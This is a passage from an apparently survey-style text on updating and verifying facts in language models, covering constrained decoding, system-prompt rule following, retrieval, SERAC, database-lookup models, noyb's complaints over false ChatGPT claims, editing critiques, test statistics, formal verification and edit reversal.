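No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so dividing by them never makes the result smaller. For the form, $Z_1$ is 0.9 and $Z_2$ is 1, so the probability of "Omar Reyes" rises from 0.30 to 0.33. This is consistent with the distortion in the table, because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no constraint, while Park and colleagues compare it with the best possible use of the constraint. The proof doesn't cover Mixtral's case, because the prompt didn't mention the five-digit length and the grammar ruled out most of the strings that satisfied the prompt. An outdated register would also break the condition, because the right answer would be impossible if nobody had entered Omar Reyes.

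In one of their experiments, models had to join the last letters of several names. Each model first reasoned freely, then a second step extracted the answer with or without constraints. The constraints raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Reasoning inside JSON, a format that labels each piece of data, instead of in plain language raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64 to 78 percent but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 86 to 77 percent.

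*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Asking three models for JSON without enforcing the format changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Such measurements are easy to get wrong. For example, an early accuracy figure of 27 percent for Qwen was incorrect because the test had cut the model's reasoning short.

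The two studies may not contradict each other, because the proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same. If a grammar applies from the first token, the model has to reason inside the prescribed fields. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that this particularly hurts models with fewer than three billion weights, which may need to write out intermediate steps. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then constraining only the final answer. However, constraints that fit the task can help a small model more than a large one, as they did for Gemma-2-2B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026).

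An answer can follow the required format and still be false. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a JSON format to follow. The best model filled in 83.0 percent of the values correctly from ordinary text, 67.2 percent from the text of scanned documents and 23.7 percent from meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the format 99.3 percent of the time, but only 46.9 percent of its answers were right in every field. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "American", and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Even so, a program that checked only the format would have passed nearly all of the wrong answers.

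### Checkers for finished answers

A program can also wait until the model has finished, then accept or reject the whole answer. Repeating this until an answer passes is called rejection sampling, and it avoids the distortion. For the form, the accepted names would be Omar Reyes 98 percent of the time and Lena Vogt 2 percent, as in the ideal procedure. About 31 percent of the model's answers would pass, so the program would need 3.3 attempts on average. With long texts and narrow rules, almost no attempts pass, and the procedure becomes too slow.

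A checker runs on the complete text, so it can apply rules that are awkward to enforce token by token, such as a rule that a letter must name the same person as mayor in its first and last paragraphs. It can also compare the name with an official record of who is mayor. That comparison would reject the librarian's name, but the model may not produce the right name when it tries again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of naming Reyes, five attempts will all fail 17 percent of the time, and the program then has to insert the name itself or leave the field empty.

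Other checkers compare a model's statements with one another. Stanford HAI describes ConCoRD, a system from Mitchell's group that keeps a list of the model's statements. A second network, trained to detect contradictions between sentences, compares each new statement with the list. Mitchell reported that this greatly reduced inconsistency. But the check would miss outdated statements that agree with each other, such as that Lena Ortiz is mayor and that she chairs the council.

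A checker also needs correctly written rules. If a model mistranslates a town charter into code, the inference engine that runs the code will apply the mistake to every case. *DeonticBench* (2026) tests how well language models apply rules from areas such as airline policy, housing and immigration. In some tests, the models translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language for logic, so that an inference engine can run them. According to *DeonticBench*, many models produced programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Models that worked without Prolog declined to answer less often than models that used it, but made more errors.

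### Rules in the system prompt

Developers most often state rules in a system prompt, a text they place before every conversation. They can change a rule by editing the prompt, and the change applies from the next conversation on. Developers who train a model on a written specification have to retrain it after each change. But a system prompt is only part of the model's input, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

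*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) documents a case in which developers changed a chatbot's behavior by editing its prompts. The chatbot guided people through reflective activities, and its prompts contained both countable rules, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, and rules about its manner. When the developers changed the instructions about length and advice, the chatbot's behavior changed accordingly. For reply length, editing the prompt worked much like editing a program, but the instruction to ask gently challenging questions had almost no effect. The chatbot challenged people in only 1.2 percent of cases, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without being challenged once.

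Language models also follow rules less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, whereas an expert system applies a long list of rules as reliably as a short one. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, many of them about words to include or avoid, and a program checked each rule. With 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any essay. This failure is less severe than it sounds, because even a model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 1.7 percent of its essays.

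People usually write a rule to make a model do something it wouldn't otherwise do, and models follow such rules less well. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of leading models as programming assistants and collected about 40,000 verdicts on whether they followed individual rules. Compliance with rules that went against the models' usual behavior was 5.8 percentage points lower than average, and the gap appeared in all 12.

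Where the rule stands matters much more. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave three open-weight models office tasks with a rule that either the user stated or an internal document contained. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Model | Rule from the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 66.0% |

Some of the gap may exist because the models never opened the relevant page, since a document affects a model's output only once its text is in the prompt. These figures are still a concern for a company that keeps its rules in a handbook and expects an AI assistant to look them up.

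A model may misapply a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In the poker experiments of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), adding the correct decision rule to the prompt did not reliably make three models follow it more often. One of them, Claude Haiku, seemed to have learned the rule already but to misapply it, so repeating it did not help.

### Retrieval

Retrieval puts facts in the prompt, much as the system prompt supplies rules, but a program selects the text for each question. Typically, the program turns the question and every passage in a collection into vectors, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt. After a mayoral election, for example, an editor adds a notice to the collection saying that Omar Reyes is mayor.

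How closely this resembles changing a line of code depends on the store. In a database with one record for each office, the editor overwrites the old name. But a collection of documents contains years of minutes and press releases that call Lena Ortiz the mayor, and the editor can't simply delete them because they were correct when written. The search program must rank the newest document first, or the model must use the dates to determine which one applies.

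In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) value retrieval because the system can cite its source and the user can decide whether to trust it. Editing a model's weights provides no such citation. A citation shows which text the model received, but the answer may still have come from the weights. According to Pinter and Elhadad, how to determine whether a given piece of text came from the retrieved source or from the weights is an open research question.

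### SERAC's notebook of corrections

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, state exactly when one of SERAC's stored corrections overrides the original model. For a question $x$, the classifier gives each correction a probability of being relevant. Let $z^*$ be the correction with the highest probability, and let $\beta$ be that probability. The system then answers

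$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $h$ is a small counterfactual model, which treats the correction as true. The original model's weights stay as they are, so an editor who deletes a correction gets the old behavior back. The same notebook and networks can also serve several models without further training.

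The classifier learns from examples of questions that a correction should and should not affect, including difficult ones. For instance, a correction that names Boris Johnson as British prime minister should affect the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" ROME's edits miss such reversed questions. A correction can also be an instruction. When the researchers entered "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive", a small chatbot that had said it didn't trust vaccines began to speak well of them. In their tests, only SERAC did well on all three tasks, which were question answering, fact-checking and dialogue. The models were small, with 770 million weights or fewer in the cases they describe.

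SERAC applies one correction at a time, which limits interference between corrections but prevents it from combining two. Its small counterfactual model must also supply any other facts the question requires. If someone asks which party Northtown's mayor belongs to, the stored correction provides the name Omar Reyes, but the small model must provide his party, even if the large model would be more reliable on that point. Mitchell said in the Stanford HAI interview that SERAC could work out the consequences of a correction to some extent but was far from perfect.

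He also suggested emptying a full notebook from time to time by training a copy of the model to imitate the original and the notebook together. This would move the corrections into the weights, where nobody could look them up or delete them one by one.

### Models that learn to look facts up

Retrieval and SERAC work with models that have already learned millions of facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, try to keep specific facts out of the weights from the beginning. Their models, also known as limited memory language models, learn in training to query a database:

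1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learns from these examples to do the same for a large collection of Wikipedia text. This yields 54.6 million fact triples, which go into the database.
2. The program inserts a lookup into the training text before each of these facts. A sentence about Northtown would contain a query for (Northtown, mayor), then the returned value "Omar Reyes".
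3. Training leaves the returned values out of the penalty. If $V$ is the set of positions with such values, the penalty is

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right query and for using the value that comes back, but not for predicting that value. After training, when the model writes a query, a program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value into the text.

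The largest of these models has 382 million weights. Zhao and colleagues had it write short biographies and scored them on how well a trusted source supported their statements. The model scored 31.9, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text and 34.0 for Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Without the database, its score fell to 12.8, which suggests that most of the facts it used came from there.

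Some facts remained in the weights, though. On a test that asks for the missing word in a statement, the model was right 58.1 percent of the time with the database and 38.5 percent without it. Some of the correct answers without it may have been guesses from the wording. Conventional retrieval did better on this test, scoring 75.8 percent against 58.7 percent for the database in a similar pair of models, perhaps because whole Wikipedia passages contain more clues than single triples.

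Zhao and colleagues tested editing by deleting the database entries on some of 200 fictional authors. The model lost those facts and kept its other abilities, whereas a leading unlearning method damaged those abilities. The researchers didn't test replacing one fact with another, although replacing a value in a database is no harder than deleting it. If a town's mayor also chairs its council, updating the entry for the mayor would still leave the old chair in place, because the database stores triples and has no rules for deriving one from another. An inference engine could update the chair, which would make the database an expert system with a language model as its interface.

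### When the store and the weights disagree

All three designs make it easy to change the stored fact, and they differ in what happens if the weights favor another answer:

| Design | What an edit changes | What the user can see | If the weights still favor Lena Ortiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A document or record | The passage the model received | The model may follow either one. |
| SERAC | An entry in a list of corrections | The correction, and its source if the editor recorded it | The correction decides if the classifier finds it relevant. Otherwise the weights do. |
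| Lookup during generation | A triple in a database | The query and the value it returned | The database supplies the value if the model sends the right query. |

When retrieved text contradicts what is stored in a model's weights, the model may follow either one. Pinter and Elhadad cite tests from 2022 in which GPT-3 often used up-to-date information from the prompt correctly but in many cases still gave an outdated answer from its weights. They suspect that facts a model has seen often in training influence its answers more, even when they are wrong or obsolete. If so, retrieval is least reliable for a well-known fact that has just changed. GPT-3 is an old model, but in the tests by Ren and colleagues, newer models with retrieval also missed some new facts. Training can help. One approach uses examples in which the prompt deliberately contradicts what the model knows, so that it learns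 to distinguish the prompt's information from its own.

A conflict is less likely with the lookup models because training discouraged them from memorizing the value. Errors occur at the query step instead, because the program accepts approximate matches. A question about Northtown could return the mayor of a town with a similar name. Zhao and colleagues point out that such errors are at least easy to trace, since the query and the result are both in the text.

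### False personal data in ChatGPT

European data protection law gives people the right to have incorrect data about themselves corrected. A company can easily make such a correction in a database. Noyb, a privacy organization in Austria, has tested this right with two complaints about ChatGPT.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT repeatedly gave for a public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was that figure. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), Noyb says that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible, and that it didn't disclose where the data came from. Noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate.

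The second complaint, from 2025, is more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story included his real hometown and the correct number and gender of his children. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI has since updated the model but Noyb still pressed its complaint. Despite the headline, it is a complaint under data protection law, not a lawsuit. Neither case appears to have led to a published decision yet.

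For both men, a company has several remedies with different effects. A filter can block any answer that mentions Schrems's birthday, but this withholds the true date along with the false one. A retrieval system can look Holmen up before answering and give accurate information, but the model is still likely to produce the false story whenever the search fails. Only a change to the weights would remove the story from the model itself, and experiments on editing and unlearning show that the old information often remains after such a change. OpenAI's statement that it could not correct the date was close to true of the weights in 2024, though it sounds evasive. It was less convincing for the product as a whole, since OpenAI could have added a correct record outside the model.

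### The case against editing models as fact stores

Pinter and Elhadad think that developers should not try to maintain facts in weights, however good the methods become. One reason they give is that training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, the model should write the same. They add that models choose words partly at random and so can give contradictory answers. This second point is a weak argument for retrieval, because the same model also writes the answers in a retrieval system, and a developer can remove the randomness by always picking the most probable token.

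They also point out that a model should challenge some questions rather than answer them. For example, replacing one agency with another can't correct a model's reply to "Which government agency faked the moon landing?" The reply should challenge the question, and a fact triple can't represent that.

Their title comes from the argument about scale. Wikidata listed more than 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts about them change faster than anyone could edit a model. Editors would have to choose which facts to update, and their choices would introduce bias. Tests for side effects mostly cover well-known facts, so obscure ones, which earlier research found easier to dislodge, may disappear without anyone noticing. Other evidence supports the argument about scale. Earlier in 2023, Mitchell had estimated that a widely used model might need hundreds to thousands of updates every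 day, and MEMIT's edits later collapsed within the first thousand.

The last argument is that keeping a set of beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Pinter and Elhadad conclude that editing will at best update the consequences of a fact approximately. But the result they cite comes from truth maintenance systems, which store their beliefs explicitly, so moving facts from the weights to a database doesn't solve the problem. The advantage of a database is that a person can find outdated entries.

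*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* responds directly to Pinter and Elhadad. Hase and his co-authors share many of their doubts about current methods but consider research on editing necessary, because models in use should be able to learn new facts and people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. This argument explains why editing is needed but doesn't show that any method can do it. Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a tool for studying how models work, which is how Meng and colleagues originally presented ROME.

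The doubts have grown since then. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) questions whether even successful edits change how a model interprets a sentence or merely exploit a shortcut. In its example, an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the model then fails when the prompt contains a negation. A shortcut from her name to "English" would cause such a failure, because it would give the same answer with or without the word "not".

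A better reason to keep working on the weights is that they still matter when a model has an outside store. Zhao and colleagues designed their models' training to keep facts out of the weights, but some facts remained, and ordinary models keep far more. A model also needs some of this knowledge to understand a question, as Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge with the example of a model that can't say whether trees have leaves. As long as an outdated fact in the weights can override the current one in the store, someone who maintains the store may also have to weaken the old fact in the model.

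## What can be checked after an edit

The fifth condition is that someone can check the result of an edit. Whether a model meets it depends on the kind of check, because people use "verified" in different ways. If Northtown's town clerk calls a chatbot's answer about the mayor verified, she may mean that someone compared the name with the election result. An engineer may mean that the edited model gave this name in a set of tests. A mathematician may mean that someone has proved the model gives this name for every input in a stated set.

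| Check | What someone does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | Compares the fact with an outside record | Whether the model gives the fact at all |
| Test | Asks the edited model a sample of questions | How the model answers other questions |
| Proof | Shows from the weights that a condition holds for every input in a set | What happens outside the set, and whether the condition fits the facts |

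Checking a fact against a source doesn't show that the edited model will state it. The QAEdit experiments used correct answers to real questions, and the edited models still got many of them wrong. Tests and proofs of what a model says also don't show that it is true. Edited models have passed tests on CounterFact's false facts, and a proof that the model always names Lena Ortiz would still be valid after she lost the election.

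### What a clean test supports

Suppose an edited model answers a share $p$ of all questions about the mayor wrongly, and a tester draws $n$ of these questions at random. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. If the tester sees none, every value of $p$ that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely can be ruled out. The limit is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

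If an edited model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A service that answers a million such questions a month could still give up to 1,000 wrong answers in that time. A single failure in $n$ tests would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$, or 0.16 percent for 3,000 tests.

The limit holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the tests, so 3,000 English questions support no conclusion about questions in Norwegian. The tests must also be independent. If a program produces them from 30 templates, the model will probably pass or fail questions from the same template together. The 3,000 tests may then provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which would put the limit near 10 percent. An editor who adjusts an edit until it passes also needs fresh questions afterwards, because the old ones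 no longer show how the model does on unseen questions.

Rare failures can escape even very large tests. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model repaired all 16 faults it had detected in networks that make medical decisions by editing their weights. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the repairs turned no correct decision into a wrong one, which puts their failure rate below about 7 per million. The researchers then searched about 20 million more requests per repair and found that two of the 14 repairs had each made one correct decision wrong. This is consistent with the earlier limit, which did not rule out rare failures.

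### Rules that must hold for every input

Some rules allow no failures, such as a rule that a chatbot must never reveal a protected witness's address. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite, deterministic test of a model's answers can certify that an edit has removed a skill. For any fixed list of prompts, a model can answer every one as if the skill were gone and still use it on another prompt. No one can test every possible prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens.

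A proof can cover infinitely many inputs by calculating with whole ranges of values. For example, one unit allows Northtown's deputy to chair a meeting if $a + b - 1.5$ is above zero. If $a$ and $b$ are each between 0.9 and 1, the result is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the unit allows this for every input in that range.

In larger networks, the calculated ranges easily become too wide. Suppose two units each pass on the same number $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that treats the two ranges separately gets a range of −1 to 1. If it splits the range of $x$ in half and handles each half separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. More splitting narrows the range further, but every round doubles the number of cases. Leading verification tools combine splitting with a tighter way of calculating the ranges, but they still run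 out of time on hard problems.

### Repairs with a guarantee

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes an editing method that guarantees the result of the edit. In a network of ReLU units, a weight affects both which units are active (above zero) and what the active ones contribute. Changing a weight can switch units on or off, which makes the effect on the output hard to calculate.

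Their method therefore makes two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which units are active. The editor changes one layer of the other copy, which computes the output. For any input $x$, the output then depends on the change $\Delta$ in a simple way:

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta$$

Here $N$ is the network before the repair, $N'$ is the repaired one, and $J_x$ is a matrix of derivatives. The equation is exact, so requirements on the output become linear inequalities in the change $\Delta$. A standard program finds the smallest change that satisfies them all or proves that no change to this layer can.

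In the paper's small example, a network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. For the layer under repair,

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The first requirement needs a $\Delta_2$ of at least 0.6. That change alone would lower the second output to −1.9, and a $\Delta_3$ of about 1.13 brings it back up to −0.2. No set of changes with a smaller total meets both requirements.

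The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a clear image of a handwritten digit and the same image in fog, and required the network to give the right label to every image on the line between them. This line can be split into a finite number of pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. If a linear function meets the requirement at both ends of a piece, it also meets it in between, so the program only has to check the ends.

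They repaired 100 such lines in a network with 88,010 weights. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by at least 2.4 points but less than 6, depending on which layer they changed. In the version with the larger loss, accuracy on foggy images outside the repair set rose from 19.5 to 65.5 percent. The network still mislabeled about a third of those images, although the guarantee held on all 100 lines. In a larger image network with 727,626 weights, the method corrected all 752 images in the repair set, most of which the network had misclassified. Even though the method makes the smallest change in the weights, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 for fine-tuning.

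ROME also solves for a smallest change under an exact condition, but it constrains one layer's output for an averaged key, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur constrain the network's final answer. *FORGE* (2026) extends guarantees about the final answer to language models by editing the final matrix. Because the token scores are linear in this matrix's weights, an editor can require "Omar" to score higher than "Lena" by a set margin after a particular prompt. The guarantee covers only the samples in the repair set.

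Checking an edit on a finite list of prompts requires no special method. If the model always picks the most probable token, running it once on each prompt shows whether the edit passes on that software and hardware. Provable repair adds a way to find an edit that passes, or to learn that none exists in a given layer. Covering prompts that nobody has listed is harder. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* does this for small models, including a simple transformer, with proofs that cover every token sequence the model can receive.

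### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Checking every case takes less work if someone already knows how the network arrives at its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 one-layer transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They first worked out the algorithm from the weights, which is what researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Attention gives far more weight to larger numbers, and the model then copies the number that gets the most. They used this explanation to shorten the proof:

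| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the three paths through the model separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

All three figures are lower limits on the share of all possible inputs that the model answers correctly. They involve no sampling, but they don't show which inputs the model gets wrong.

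The shorter proofs give weaker results because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that follow no known pattern, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. If 100 parts of a network can each shift a score by 0.1, random shifts will typically add up to about 1, but the proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, and it should get worse as networks get deeper.

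Each of their proofs combines a general argument, valid for any weights in this type of network, with a calculation on the particular weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the calculation as a verifier program that returns a worst-case limit. After an edit, someone would only have to run that program again. If the edit made the network work differently, the new limit would still be true, though it might be too low to be useful. Only tests, not a proof, support the claim that the Python version of the Breakout network matches the original.

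### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of verification tools compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight participating teams. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven. These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

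| Network | Weights | What a tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the same label. |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each color value by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same. |
| Image networks for 100 or 200 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels leave the label the same. |
| VGG-16, an image network | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values leave the label the same. |

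The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But each problem covers only a limited set of inputs, often small variations on one image. Attention makes verification harder, as size does, so the designers of the transformer test cut the number of layers to two or three, and the transformers are much smaller than VGG-16. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two transformers.

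*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, predicts the same next token when the vectors that represent a text shift by a tiny amount. At one such distance, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The shift is so small that these certificates almost certainly don't cover any other wording of the text. They are strong evidence rather than proof, because the method relies on an error estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 2, which was chosen after a factor of 1.5 let some false certificates through.

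The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. The organizers eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

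### What would have to be proved about the mayor

Even a verification tool that could handle Llama would need a precise definition of the property to prove. Such a property is easy to define for an image classifier, because the inputs are ranges of pixel values and the output is a label, but there is no comparable definition for "the model answers truthfully about the mayor of Northtown."

To prove that an edit changed the mayor from Lena Ortiz to Omar Reyes, somebody would first have to specify which texts ask about the current mayor and which answers are correct. "Who runs the town hall?" is such a question, but the same words in a novel may refer to an invented character, and a question about last year's budget may call for Ortiz. The answer "Ortiz's successor" identifies Reyes without using his name, while "Omar Reyes, according to a false rumor" is wrong even though it includes the name.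 Research on editing states such requirements only in words. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, requires the right answer to every rephrased or dependent question. No program can list these questions. Another language model could judge them, but the proof would then depend on a model that nobody had verified.

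To verify the sentence classifiers in the competition, researchers replaced meaning with something measurable. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers wrote many variations of each question, turned them into vectors with another network, and drew the smallest box that contains those vectors. A tool then has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The box may leave out an unusual wording of the question and include a sentence that means something else. The proof also does not cover the network that produces the vectors.

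Narrower properties, such as a certain word never appearing in an answer, are easier to define. A separate program can usually check the model's answers for these properties more simply, because its code is short enough to verify.

### Undoing an edit

When a check fails, restoring a saved copy of the weights exactly undoes every edit made since that copy, as restoring an earlier version does with code. Removing one edit from the middle of a sequence is harder, because later edits were fitted to weights that already contained it.

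The towns from the earlier example show why. Suppose a layer's output is a single number, and Northtown and Southtown have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An editor sets Northtown's value to 1 and then Southtown's value to 1, each time with the smallest possible change. Later, the editor subtracts the first change:

| Step | Weights | Northtown's value | Southtown's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
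| Edit Northtown | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Edit Southtown | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Subtract Northtown's edit | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.24 | 0.4 |

Removing the first edit does not return Northtown's value to 0, and Southtown's edit no longer works. The first edit had already raised Southtown's value to 0.6, so the second added only the missing 0.4. Lines of code can also depend on one another, but a programmer can find those dependencies by reading the code. The safe remedy is again to apply the remaining edits to the original weights, which requires a saved copy of those weights and a complete list of the edits.

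Someone who downloads an edited model may not have the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found that removing the strongest components of an edited matrix brings the model's answers close to the original ones, but this removes every edit at once. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only harmful edits and keep useful ones. Their method weakens selected entries within the strongest components. They made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50 without using the original weights.

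The results depended heavily on the model and the editing method. With ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model's next token matched the original model's for 96 percent of the reversed facts and the edited model's for 74 percent of the facts meant to stay edited. With MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the figures were 59 and 55 percent. On that Llama model, editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit also reached 59 percent on the reversed facts and preserved 77 percent of the others.
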